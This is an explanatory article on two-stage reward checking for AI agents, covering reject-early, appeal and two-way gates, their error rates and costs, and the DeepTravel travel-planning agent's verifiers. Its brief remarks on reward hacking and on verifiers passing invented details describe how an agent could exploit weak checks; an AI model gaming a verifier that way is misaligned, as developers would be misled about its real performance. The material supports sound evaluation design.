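# Coarse-then-fine reward checking: what it saves and what it gets wrong when a cheap check can end the evaluation

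## What coarse-then-fine reward checking is

Coarse-then-fine reward checking scores an AI agent's work in two stages. A coarse check of the whole attempt runs first, and a check of the details, which takes more computation, runs only if the coarse check doesn't settle the score. Developers use the method in benchmark evaluation, to measure how often an agent succeeds, and in reinforcement learning, where the scores are used to update the model. It saves computation, but most of its problems arise because the coarse check is fallible and its verdict is final for some attempts.

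A travel-planning example illustrates the two stages. In *DeepTravel*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a travel-planning agent for DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. The paper includes one of the agent's attempts, for a user in Suzhou who has to reach the Wuhan Conference Center before 3 p.m. on 26 June and would like to stay near the river. The agent searched for direct high-speed trains leaving before noon, then for riverside hotels for that night. Its plan offered two trains, the G3124 at 06:54 and the D3056 at 08:06, and two hotels, one of them 233 metres from the river beach.

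Someone checking this plan could read the request and the plan once and ask whether the traveller arrives in time, on the right day, with a hotel near the water. Or they could go through the attempt search by search, checking whether the train results list a G3124 at 06:54 and whether the hotel results give that hotel and that distance. The two checks can disagree. A plan built on a train that does not run may look flawless on that first reading, since an invented train can leave at whatever time suits the traveller.

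A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including every action, every tool result and the final answer. A *turn*, or step, is one agent action and its result, such as the train search and the list of trains. A *verifier* is a program or model that decides whether an attempt, or part of it, is correct. A model verifier often uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that it applies one by one. The *reward* is the resulting number, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The *coarse check* comes first, uses little compute and usually covers the whole trajectory or its final result. The *fine check* comes later and uses more compute because it examines single turns, considers more evidence or uses a stronger judge.

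### From verdict to training signal

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts rather than from a correct itinerary. The verifier scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the text and tool calls in rewarded attempts more likely and those in unrewarded attempts less likely. A pass/fail reward on the whole trajectory reduces everything the agent did to a single bit. *TSPO* (2026), a study of agents that search for information over several turns, points out that an attempt with sound searches and a wrong final answer gets the same 0 as an attempt that went wrong from the start.

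Group-relative training, a common family of methods, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The best-known example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Older methods train a separate model to estimate how well an attempt should do, and GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. Suppose that the agent tries the Wuhan trip eight times and two of the plans pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing plan is 0.75 above it and each failing plan is 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences by the spread of rewards in the group, then makes the plans above the average more likely and the plans below it less likely. If all eight plans fail, or all eight pass, every difference is 0 and the task produces no update. Such a group still takes as much computation to generate as any other, so *DAPO* (2025),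 an open-source training system, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. In the training runs behind *TSPO*, with five attempts to a group, at least 40 percent of groups were entirely wrong throughout normal training. Groups with one or two successes are only slightly more useful, because the update then depends on those few attempts, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes. The problem comes from comparing attempts within the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) mentions that scoring each attempt against a fixed constant would still give a unanimous group an update.

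The description so far assumes that the verdicts are correct, but a verifier can accept a bad attempt, which is a *false pass* (a false positive), or reject a good one, which is a *false failure* (a false negative). The plan with the invented train is a false pass if the verifier accepts it. If a judge misreads the timetable and rejects a plan that would have worked, that is a false failure. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the true correctness of an answer and the reward it receives as two separate quantities. The distinction matters because the training algorithm has access only to the reward. A false pass during training makes the behaviour behind it more frequent, whereas in an evaluation it makes one recorded result wrong.

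### Why not run the fine check every time

The fine check of one trajectory may require a model call for every turn, a running copy of the software the agent used or, for a large program, hours of tests. Training repeats this for thousands of attempts. Ning and colleagues used about 500 travel requests with eight attempts at each, so one pass through the data produces about 4,000 trajectories and, by their count, 12,883 tool calls. If each tool result needs one call to the judge, checking every turn takes nearly 13,000 calls, while checking each plan once takes about 4,000. Their judge was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the larger of the two agents they were training.

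A strong judge can cost more than it saves. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared models that watch a coding agent and halt runs that seem bound to fail. On software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the larger Claude Opus 5 was the best monitor at telling failing runs from successful ones. But its checks cost an estimated $127 over 425 runs and raised the cost of each solved task by about a third. The small monitor that Liang and colleagues trained for the purpose cost 44 cents on the same runs, but it stopped none of the failing ones at the threshold they set.

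### Three forms of gate

A *gate* is the rule by which the result of the coarse check determines whether the fine check runs. It comes in three forms.

A *reject-early gate* ends the evaluation with a failure when the coarse check fails, so only outputs that pass go on to the fine check. DeepTravel uses such a gate. If a plan as a whole fails, it gets a reward of 0 and the turn-by-turn check never runs.

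An *appeal gate* works the other way round. It accepts whatever the coarse check passes and sends only the failures to a second check. Tuberculosis screening offers an example, which Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, use to illustrate the general scheme: suspected patients whose sputum shows nothing under the microscope go on to a genetic test. (A positive test plays the part of a pass here.)

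A *two-way gate* settles clear cases of either kind at the coarse check and sends on only the unclear ones. CDC's *Interpretation and Use of the Western Blot Assay for Serodiagnosis*, a now-obsolete 1989 guideline from the US public health agency, used this approach for HIV blood tests. A blot with any two of three specified protein bands was positive, and a blot with no bands was negative. Any other pattern was indeterminate and called for follow-up, sometimes over many months.

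The type of gate determines which of the coarse check's mistakes the fine check can correct. With a reject-early gate, the fine check can catch false passes, but good attempts that fail the coarse check stay rejected. An appeal gate rechecks rejected attempts, so it can correct wrongful rejections but not false passes. A two-way gate leaves both kinds of error uncorrected when the coarse check was confident.

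Pokharel and colleagues put figures on the difference with a simulation of COVID-19 testing, in which a quick antigen test comes first and a slower, more accurate PCR test second. They imagined 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 were infected:

| Testing rule | Infected people missed | Healthy people called infected | PCR tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR for everyone | 2,000 | 1,600 | 100,000 |
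| PCR only after a positive antigen test (reject-early) | 7,400 | 48 | 16,400 |
| PCR only after a negative antigen test (appeal) | 600 | 3,952 | 83,600 |

Each gated rule makes fewer errors of one kind than universal PCR and more of the other, and the number of PCR tests avoided differs fivefold between the rules. The simulation assumes that the two tests err independently. That assumption is generous for AI verifiers, because the coarse and fine checks may be two prompts to the same model and may miss the same things.

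### Why a failure tells more than a pass

A coarse check usually tests a *necessary condition*, something that every good attempt must satisfy. For the Wuhan trip, one such condition is arriving before three o'clock. A plan that arrives at four can be rejected without looking up its hotels, but one that arrives on time may still contain the invented train or a hotel with no free rooms. Coarse checks tend to take this form because one violation is enough to reject an attempt, whereas certifying an attempt as good means ruling out every violation, which can be as hard as doing the task.

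Xu and colleagues call this situation one-sided verifiability, and they measured it for three kinds of check: the public sample tests that come with programming problems, checks of format and basic rules in logic puzzles, and a language model's search for errors in its own solutions to olympiad math problems. Between 96 and 100 percent of the answers these checks rejected were wrong, but so were between 20 and 78 percent of the answers that passed.

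Rejections by the sample tests and the puzzle rules are always correct, provided the check states its condition correctly, because a correct answer cannot violate a necessary condition. A model that looks for errors, however, can reject a valid solution. In these measurements it seldom did, but it also flagged only 9 to 13 percent of the wrong solutions. As the coarse check of a reject-early gate, it would do little harm but save almost no computation, because nearly every wrong solution would still go on to the fine check.

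How reliable a pass is also depends on the tasks. With the smaller of the two models that Xu and colleagues tested, the sample tests caught 88 percent of the wrong programs on the benchmark TACO and 91 percent on CodeContests. But 65 percent of the passing programs on TACO were wrong, compared with 21 percent on CodeContests. These figures imply that about 6 in 100 programs were right on TACO and about 25 in 100 on CodeContests. When few programs are right, even a small share of the wrong ones passing can outnumber them.

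Some coarse checks predict the final verdict instead of testing a necessary condition. The small monitor in *StopLoss*, for example, reads the agent's last three actions and their results and estimates the probability that the run will fail. A run can look unpromising midway and still succeed, so such a check also stops good runs. How many it stops depends on where its makers set the threshold and how well that threshold carries over to new tasks. Liang and colleagues aimed to lose at most 5 percent of the successful runs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, they lost 1 percent on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a costlier set, the same monitor stopped 28 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, though it still lowered the estimated cost of each solved task by 24 percent.

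### Older cascades

The idea is older than language models. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, detected faces by running each small window of a photograph through a series of increasingly complex classifiers, any of which could reject it for good. The full cascade had over 6,000 features, but an average window needed only about 10 feature evaluations because almost no windows contained a face. One test set had 507 faces in 75 million windows. In medicine, CDC's *Recommendations for Test Performance and Interpretation from the Second National Conference*, which followed a 1994 meeting on Lyme disease, called for a sensitive first test, then a Western blot only if the result was positive or equivocal. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied the cascade to language models, though to produce answers rather than to score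 attempts. A small scoring model rates the cheap model's answer, and the system returns that answer if the score clears a threshold. Otherwise it asks the next, more expensive model. On a set of financial headlines, this cost 80 percent less than using GPT-4 alone and was slightly more accurate. The saving depends on the cheap model being right most of the time. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) objects that small models often fail on complex tasks, and that each failure adds the cost of a full call to the large model to what was already spent on the small one.

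## How a gate changes cost and error rates

If the two checks err independently, seven numbers determine what a gate costs and how often it errs. The *success rate* p is the share of attempts that are truly good. The coarse check has a cost per attempt c₁, a false-pass rate a₁ (the share of bad attempts it accepts) and a false-failure rate b₁ (the share of good attempts it rejects). The corresponding values for the fine check are c₂, a₂ and b₂. Independence means that a₂ and b₂ are the same whether the coarse check accepted or rejected the attempt.

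### Reject-early gates

A bad attempt passes a reject-early gate only if it fools both checks, so the gate's false-pass rate is a₁a₂. A good attempt can fail at either check. The coarse check rejects a share b₁ of the good attempts and the fine check rejects a share b₂ of the rest, which makes b₁ + (1 − b₁)b₂ in all. Every attempt goes through the coarse check. The fine check runs only on the good attempts that pass, p(1 − b₁) of the total, and on the bad ones that slip through, (1 − p)a₁ of the total. The expected cost per attempt is therefore:

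c₁ + c₂ × [p(1 − b₁) + (1 − p)a₁]

Running the fine check on every attempt costs c₂ per attempt. If the coarse check costs c₁, using it as a gate lowers the average cost when it rejects more than c₁/c₂ of attempts. For example, a coarse check that costs a twentieth as much as the fine check has to reject more than 5 percent of attempts to save anything.

In this invented example, an agent succeeds on 30 percent of its attempts. The coarse check costs 1 unit, accepts 40 percent of bad attempts and rejects 3 percent of good ones. The fine check costs 20 units, accepts 10 percent of bad attempts and rejects 8 percent of good ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are good and 700 are bad. The coarse check passes 291 good attempts and 280 bad ones, and the other 429 immediately get a reward of 0. The fine check therefore runs 571 times instead of 1,000, which lowers the average cost per attempt from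 20 units to 12.4, including the coarse check.

The fine check alone would accept 70 bad attempts and reject 24 good ones. Adding the gate lowers false passes to 28, or 4 percent of the bad attempts, and raises false failures to 32, or 10.8 percent of the good ones. The share of accepted attempts that are bad falls from about a fifth to just under a tenth.

Most of the saving comes from rejecting bad attempts, so it shrinks as the agent improves. At a success rate of 80 percent, the coarse check rejects 14 percent of attempts and the saving falls from 38 percent to 9 percent. Above a success rate of about 96.5 percent, gated evaluation costs more than running the fine check on every attempt.

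### Appeal and two-way gates

The appeal gate instead runs the fine check only on attempts that the coarse check rejects. A good attempt therefore fails only if both checks reject it, but a bad attempt passes if either check accepts it. This gate costs less than the fine check alone when c₁/c₂ is below the share of attempts that the coarse check *passes*. The table gives each formula, followed by its value in the invented example.

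| Rule | False-pass rate | False-failure rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine check alone | a₂ = 10% | b₂ = 8% | c₂ = 20 |
| Reject-early gate | a₁a₂ = 4% | b₁ + (1 − b₁)b₂ = 10.8% | c₁ + c₂[p(1 − b₁) + (1 − p)a₁] = 12.4 |
| Appeal gate | a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂ = 46% | b₁b₂ = 0.2% | c₁ + c₂[pb₁ + (1 − p)(1 − a₁)] = 9.6 |

In this example, the appeal gate costs the least of the three but would be useless because it accepts nearly half of the bad attempts. The coarse check seldom rejects good work but often accepts bad work, which suits a reject-early gate. An appeal gate needs the opposite. If the error rates were swapped, so that the coarse check accepted 3 percent of bad attempts and rejected 40 percent of good ones, the appeal gate's false-pass rate would be 12.7 percent and its false-failure rate 3.2 percent. It would save 15 percent of the cost at a 30 percent success rate and 44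 percent at an 80 percent success rate, because with this gate a better agent means fewer appeals.

The error formulas come from medical statistics. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive them for pairs of tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, and also calculate how common a disease must be for the two gates to need equally many second tests. When first tests are right 90 to 95 percent of the time on both the sick and the healthy, this crossover is at a prevalence close to one half, and reject-early gates need fewer second tests below it. With the lopsided coarse check of the original example, the crossover is at a success rate of about 18 percent.

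A two-way gate requires two more numbers because its coarse check has three possible results. If the coarse check accepts a share A of the bad attempts outright and marks a share U as unclear, and the fine check accepts a share a₂ of the unclear ones, the gate's false-pass rate is A + U·a₂. Similarly, if the coarse check rejects a share R of the good attempts outright and marks a share V as unclear, and the fine check rejects a share b₂ of the unclear ones, the false-failure rate is R + V·b₂. The cost is c₁ + c₂[pV + (1 − p)U].

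Reject-early and appeal gates lower one error rate but raise the other. A two-way gate can lower both if the coarse check errs less often on the attempts it settles itself than the fine check does in general. Suppose that the coarse check in the example accepted 5 percent of bad attempts outright, found 35 percent unclear and rejected the rest, while it rejected 3 percent of good attempts, found 37 percent unclear and accepted the rest. The gate would then have a false-pass rate of 8.5 percent, a false-failure rate of 6 percent and a cost of 8.1 units, all lower than with the fine check alone. These figures are also invented, and the formulas favor the gate by assuming that the fine check does as well on unclear attempts as on others, when attempts that are unclear to the coarse check may well be harder for the fine check too.

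Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) list the medical names for these rules in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. A reject-early gate is called "believe the negative", an appeal gate "believe the positive", and a two-way gate "believe the extreme".

### Stopping early does not change the verdict

A reject-early gate has the same error rates as running both checks on every attempt and requiring the attempt to pass both. Either way, an attempt that fails the coarse check fails overall, whatever the result of the fine check. The gate's extra false failures therefore don't come from skipping fine checks. Böttcher and colleagues make the same point about tests given one after the other and tests given together, which have identical error rates and differ only in the number of tests.

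In the example, running both checks on every attempt would use 21 units per attempt instead of 12.4 and would reject the same 32 good attempts. The fine check alone rejects 24 of the 300. It would have accepted the other 8, but they fail because the rule requires a pass from the coarse check. To accept them, the designers would have to change the rule or improve the coarse check.

The equivalence requires fixed checks but not independent errors. If the fine check's prompt mentions that the attempt has already passed a first check, the judge may become more lenient. A judge that samples its answers can also give different verdicts on two runs, so the two procedures then agree on average but not on every attempt.

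Whether to gate a score and whether to skip computation are separate design choices. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested models on 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an acquisition offer or drafting a performance plan for a difficult employee. Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria, of which five are mandatory. An output that fails any mandatory criterion scores 0. Any other output scores 0.40, plus up to 0.35 for five criteria on depth and up to 0.25 for five on excellence. The scoring rule works like a reject-early gate, but the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, still evaluates all 15 criteria in separate parallel calls before the rule combines the results.

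Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models, met all five mandatory criteria on 27.9 percent of its tasks. If the judge had checked those first and the other ten only after a pass, it would have needed an average of 7.8 calls per task instead of 15, and the scores would have been the same. But Maloo would have missed one of the benchmark's main findings, that outputs scoring 0 still met about half of the non-mandatory criteria, which suggests competent work on the wrong problem. Parallel calls also finish sooner than sequential ones, and Böttcher and colleagues give the same reason for sometimes running slow laboratory tests together.

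Requiring five passes also makes wrongful failures more likely. If the judge wrongly failed 2 percent of the criteria that an output met, with independent errors, then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent, of the outputs that deserved to pass would score 0. The same calculation applies, with a larger exponent, when a verifier checks every turn of a long trajectory.

A milder penalty can make it impossible to skip the remaining criteria. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, uses both gates and "blockers". One gate requires the agent to leave the repository's own tests untouched, and a run that fails it scores 0. A failed blocker instead caps the score, for example at 0.60. A grader could stop after a failed gate because the score is already 0, but after a failed blocker it has to evaluate the other criteria, because the score is the lower of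 the cap and their weighted sum.

### When both checks miss the same things

The product a₁a₂ gives the correct false-pass rate only if the two checks make their errors on bad attempts independently. In the worst case for the example, every bad attempt that fools the fine check also fools the coarse one. All 70 of those attempts then reach the fine check and pass, so the gate adds no accuracy and the false-pass rate stays at 10 percent. The saving is still 38 percent, because it depends only on what the coarse check does.

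Without any assumption about dependence, the gate's false-pass rate can be anywhere from 0 to the smaller of a₁ and a₂, which is 0 to 10 percent in the example. (The lower limit is above 0 only if a₁ + a₂ > 1.) Its false-failure rate is between the larger of b₁ and b₂ and their sum, or 8 to 11 percent. Böttcher and colleagues give these limits, known as the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, for any number of tests.

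Between the extremes, the usual correction adds a covariance term to the product, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep. If r is the correlation between the two checks' verdicts on bad attempts, the false-pass rate becomes:

a₁a₂ + r × √[a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂)]

In the example, a correlation of 0.25 raises the rate from 4 percent to 7.7 percent, and a correlation of 0.41 brings it back to 10 percent. This is the highest correlation possible with these error rates, because one check accepts four times as many bad attempts as the other. A correlation that looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 1 can therefore mean that the coarse check also passes every bad attempt the fine check passes.

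Fanshawe and colleagues show how far the assumption of independent errors can be off, using a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If errors were independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive would find 99 percent of cancers, but the second test missed the same patient as the first, so the figure stayed at 90 percent. The 1,299 patients without cancer are better evidence, since ten cancers are too few to settle much. Independence predicts that 81 percent of them would test negative both times, and 86 percent did. Repeating one test is an extreme case, but different products can share errors too. Böttcher and colleagues examined nine COVID-19 antibody tests and found that, averaged over all pairs, both tests were positive on infected samples 42 percent more often than independence predicts. On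 uninfected samples, the results were almost independent.

Language models used as judges seem to share many errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a result that nine frontier judges together were worth about two independent votes.

Developers should therefore measure the fine check on the attempts that reach it. Pokharel and colleagues point out that when two tests depend on each other, the accuracy of the second differs according to the result of the first. In the worst case above, the fine check accepts 10 percent of all bad attempts but 25 percent of the bad attempts that reach it (70 out of 280). A validation set drawn from all attempts would give the 10 percent figure, but the gate's false passes depend on the 25 percent figure. The best coarse check tests for different faults than the fine check does. For example, if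 the fine check compares an itinerary with the search results, the coarse check might test dates and arithmetic.

### Ordering several checks

When an attempt must pass three or more checks, their order affects the cost but not the verdict, again because the checks are fixed. The lowest-cost order runs the checks from the lowest to the highest ratio of cost to probability of rejecting an attempt. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the subject, gives this rule for systems in which every test must pass. Where a single pass is enough, as in an appeal gate, the ratio uses the probability of passing instead. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), three researchers reached the first rule independently between 1960 and 1969.

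Suppose check X costs x and rejects a share s of attempts, while check Y costs y and rejects a share t. Running X first costs x + (1 − s)y on average, and running Y first costs y + (1 − t)x. Running X first therefore costs less exactly when x/s is smaller than y/t. In the invented example, the coarse check costs 1 and rejects 42.9 percent of attempts, a ratio of 2.3. The fine check costs 20 and rejects 65.4 percent, a ratio of 30.6. Putting the fine check first would raise the average cost from 12.4 to 20.3. When every check costs the same, as with one judge call per criterion, the lowest-cost order starts with the criterion that attempts fail most often.

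With more than two checks, the rule requires that they reject attempts independently of one another, and independent errors don't guarantee this. Both checks in a pair tend to reject bad attempts, so an attempt that passes one is more likely to pass the other. Overlap between checks can make the rule pick the wrong order. Suppose that check A costs 1 and rejects 40 percent of attempts, check B costs 2 and rejects the same ones, and check C costs 3 and rejects 30 percent of attempts regardless of the others. The ratios are 2.5, 5 and 10, so the rule gives the order A, B, C, at an average cost of 4.0. The order A, C, B costs 3.64, because B rejects nothing that passes A. Dropping B lowers the average cost to 2.8 and changes no verdict. A practical fix is to choose the first check by the rule, measure how often each remaining check rejects the attempts that passed, and apply the rule again to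 those figures.

The rule also assumes that the checks can run in any order, which is not always possible. For example, a program must compile before tests can run on it. *Time-critical testing and search problems* notes that efficient methods exist for some patterns of ordering constraints, but that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary constraints, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

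Finally, the developers have to know the rejection probabilities, which change while a model trains. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in which the tester knows only a set of possible probabilities. It treats the choice of order as a game against an adversary who picks the probabilities from the set that make testing use the most resources, and looks for the order that uses the fewest resources in that worst case.

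### What the logs leave out

With a reject-early gate, only the attempts that pass the coarse check get a second verdict. Estimating the coarse check's false-failure rate from attempts with two verdicts will always give zero, because all of those attempts passed. In the invented example, 9 of the 429 rejected attempts (about 2 percent) are good, but the log doesn't show this.

Medical researchers call the resulting error partial verification bias. As *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains, it arises when patients with a positive first test are more likely to get the definitive test than those with a negative one. Leaving out the unverified patients makes the first test look better at finding disease, and worse at recognising health, than it is. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers,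 2008) gives a made-up example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the standard correction, due to Begg and Greenes, which applies the proportions found among verified patients to the unverified ones. If 5 of 40 biopsied patients with normal scans have cancer, then about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans do. About 67 of the 100 with abnormal scans have it, so the scan detects 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 percent. If an abnormal scan corresponds to a pass, the correction raises the false-failure rate from an apparent 9 percent to 43 percent.

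The equivalent for a gate is to run a further check on some of the rejected attempts. These should be chosen at random, because the correction assumes that only the first test's result affected which cases were verified. Choosing the rejections that engineers find suspicious would violate that assumption.

Small audits give unstable estimates. In the scan example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 patients would raise the corrected detection rate from 57 to 77 percent, and finding one would raise it to 87 percent. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the correction is inadequate when there are few missed cases, even in large studies. This problem applies to a good coarse check because it rejects few good attempts. Auditing a tenth of the rejections in the invented example means running the fine check on 43 attempts, which uses up 11 percent of the saving. The sample would contain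 about one good attempt on average, and none roughly 40 percent of the time. Finding 20 good attempts would require auditing about 950 rejections. Auditing every rejection would use up more than the gate saves.

The larger difficulty is deciding which audited attempts are good. The 429 rejections include 9 good attempts and 420 bad ones. If the fine check audits them all, it accepts about 50, of which 8 are good and 42 are bad. Treating all the accepted attempts as good would put the coarse check's false-failure rate at about 15 percent, when it is 3 percent. An auditor has to accept fewer than about 2 percent of the bad attempts before most of what it accepts is good.

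Developers can correct part of the error with the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which Böttcher and colleagues extend to combined tests. It subtracts the fine check's false-pass rate, a₂, from the share of rejections that the check accepts, then divides the result by 1 − a₂ − b₂. In the example, this gives (0.117 − 0.10)/0.82, or 2.1 percent, the correct share of good attempts among the rejections. But the result is very sensitive to a₂. If developers believed that the fine check accepted 8 percent of bad attempts instead of 10, they would estimate 4.4 percent, and if they believed 11.7 percent, they would estimate zero. They also need the false-pass rate on *rejected* attempts, which correlated errors can change. If every bad attempt that passes the fine check also passes the coarse one, the audit has no false passes, but the gate doesn't improve on the fine check's accuracy either.

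Using a stronger arbiter, such as a human expert, is the more reliable solution. The fine check can screen the audited rejections first and pass only the ones it accepts to the expert. The expert would then review about 50 attempts instead of 429, and the screening would lose less than one of the 9 good ones on average. This gives the audit its own reject-early gate, with the original fine check as the coarse check.

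When the coarse check rejects many correct responses, a less accurate auditor is good enough. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that answer checkers had rejected, in which 38.5 percent were correct and had mostly been rejected over differences in language, formatting or notation. If the fine check from the example audited a similar set, about 85 percent of the responses it accepted would be correct, compared with 16 percent in the example. Gupta and Joshi also describe a training method that sends about 10 percent of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier model and uses the results to estimate the false-failure rate during training. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the small verifier. In the same study, a language-model verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark, while the rule-based checker had no false positives.

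## DeepTravel: checking a travel plan as a whole before checking each turn

DeepTravel trains its agent with a reject-early gate in which a language model makes both checks. A program could not easily make them, because a travel request has no single correct answer to compare a plan with. Two travellers with the same dates and destination may want different trips. Ning and colleagues therefore wrote rubrics for a judge model, which applies some to the whole plan and others to each turn.

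### The agent and its training environment

The agent has six tools. Five search for flights, trains, hotels, places and web pages, and the sixth plans routes within a city. The agent has at most eight turns to gather information and deliver an itinerary.

Training on live travel data is difficult because prices and free rooms change between identical searches, and the services limit queries per second. Ning and colleagues built a sandbox that stores results from the real services, refreshes them daily and saves the results of new searches. The agent can then retry a request it failed and find the same trains and hotels. In a comparison run with the live services, tool calls succeeded less often and the reward showed no clear improvement.

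The agents started as two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They first learned to imitate about 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 trajectories that had passed the verifiers, then trained with reinforcement learning on the 500 travel requests.

### The two verifiers

The coarse check, which Ning and colleagues call the trajectory-level verifier, gives DeepSeek-R1 the user's request and the agent's final answer but none of the tool results. Six rubrics cover whether the answer is complete, addresses the main requirement, has sound logic, meets the other constraints, meets specific requests, and includes a backup plan. The judge explains its assessment and chooses one of six conclusions, ranging from "Very satisfied" to "Dissatisfied, incomplete answer".

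If this verifier finds a violation, the reward is 0 and the evaluation ends. DeepTravel doesn't state which of the six conclusions count as violations, and two of them fall between a clear pass and a clear failure. One describes a very good plan that doesn't address unexpected situations, and the other describes a basically satisfactory plan that misses some constraint or specific request. If the first counts as a violation, the verifier rejects itineraries that most travellers could use.

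The fine check, or turn-level verifier, runs only on plans that pass the coarse check. It examines every turn before the final answer, and the judge now also receives that turn's tool result. One rubric covers whether the tool call was logical and had the right parameters, and the other covers whether the answer reports the tool result accurately. The reward is 1 only if every turn passes.

Suppose a traveller in Nanjing has to reach a trade fair in Guangzhou by 2 p.m. on 10 March and wants a hotel for under 500 yuan a night. (This request and both plans are invented.) One attempt proposes a flight that lands at 1:20 p.m., followed by a 70-minute metro ride. The judge can see from the plan and the request alone that the traveller will arrive at 2:30, half an hour late. The reward is 0 after one judge call, and the judge never compares the flight and hotel details with the search results.

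Another attempt proposes a flight that lands at 10:40 a.m. and a hotel at 460 yuan, although the hotel search returned a price of 640 yuan. The plan passes the trajectory-level verifier. The judge then approves the flight-search turn, finds the wrong price when it checks the hotel-search turn, and approves the route-planner turn. The reward is again 0, this time after four judge calls.

Checking the route planner was unnecessary because the wrong price had already determined the reward. The turn-level verifier could stop at the first failure, which would make it a chain of reject-early gates, but Ning and colleagues describe it as assessing each turn and don't mention stopping. If the judge makes no mistakes and exactly one of seven turns is faulty, with each equally likely, stopping at the first failure would take four calls on average instead of seven. It would save no calls on valid plans.

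### Requiring every turn to pass

Wrongful failures accumulate over turns as they do over mandatory criteria. If the judge wrongly fails a share b of sound turns, and its errors are independent, a valid plan with n turns fails with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. If b is 2 percent, this probability is 6 percent over three turns, 13 percent over seven, 18 percent over ten and 45 percent over thirty. To keep it at 2 percent over ten turns, the judge could wrongly fail only about one sound turn in 500.

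DeepTravel's eight-turn limit keeps the problem small because it leaves seven turns for tool calls if the last one delivers the itinerary. An agent that works for fifty turns would need a far more accurate judge to use the same rule.

The judge's errors may not be independent, because it assesses the same itinerary at every turn. If it misreads a date and fails every turn as a result, the total stays at 2 percent. The total over ten turns is highest, at 20 percent, when the errors never coincide, so assuming independence gives a figure close to the worst case.

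The rule does less to prevent false passes. If the judge overlooks 20 percent of misreported tool results, a plan with one misreported price gets past that turn's check 20 percent of the time, whether it has three turns or ten, and a plan with two misreported results gets past both checks 4 percent of the time. Extra turns therefore make a valid plan more likely to be wrongly rejected without making a single false detail much easier to catch.

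In training, this difference favours agents that search less. With the 2 percent error rate, a valid plan based on three searches earns its reward 94 percent of the time, while one based on seven earns it 87 percent of the time. Ning and colleagues track the average number of turns during training and treat unusually few turns as a possible sign of reward hacking. Random judge errors could lower this average even if the agent had found nothing to exploit.

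Some failures under this rule would be systematic. An agent might search for trains on the wrong date, notice the mistake and search again. Its itinerary could be correct in every detail, but a judge that applied the rubric on tool parameters literally would fail the turn with the wrong date, and the whole attempt would get 0. DeepTravel is meant to produce an agent that reflects on tool results and corrects its own course, so it matters a good deal how the judge treats corrected mistakes.

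### What the experiments measured

Ning and colleagues tested the agents on 1,000 synthetic requests, half of them with constraints such as a budget, and on 6,224 real requests from DiDi's business travel app, where they had deployed the system. Their main measure is the final pass rate, the share of itineraries that pass the verifiers. On the real requests, the 32-billion-parameter agent reached 62.8 percent. K2 was the best of the nine comparison models at 53.6 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 52.9 percent and OpenAI's o3 reached 29.2 percent. Training raised the smaller agent's pass rate from 26.7 to 49.8 percent.

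The same verifiers selected the fine-tuning examples, supplied the reward and computed these pass rates. A higher score can therefore reflect better planning, a better fit to what these verifiers accept, or both. Human annotators separately judged 50 sampled cases and passed 82 percent of the larger agent's itineraries, compared with 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 percent for Qwen3-32B before training.

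Ning and colleagues measured what each verifier contributes by training the smaller agent without one or the other. The table gives the percentage of itineraries that passed, according to the judge in the first three columns and human annotators in the last.

| Reward used in training | Hard requests, no constraints | Hard requests, with constraints | Real requests | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
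| Both verifiers | 20.2 | 21.4 | 49.8 | 70 |
| Turn-level verifier only | 18.2 | 20.8 | 26.5 | 66 |
| Trajectory-level verifier only | 5.3 | 10.8 | 32.5 | 58 |

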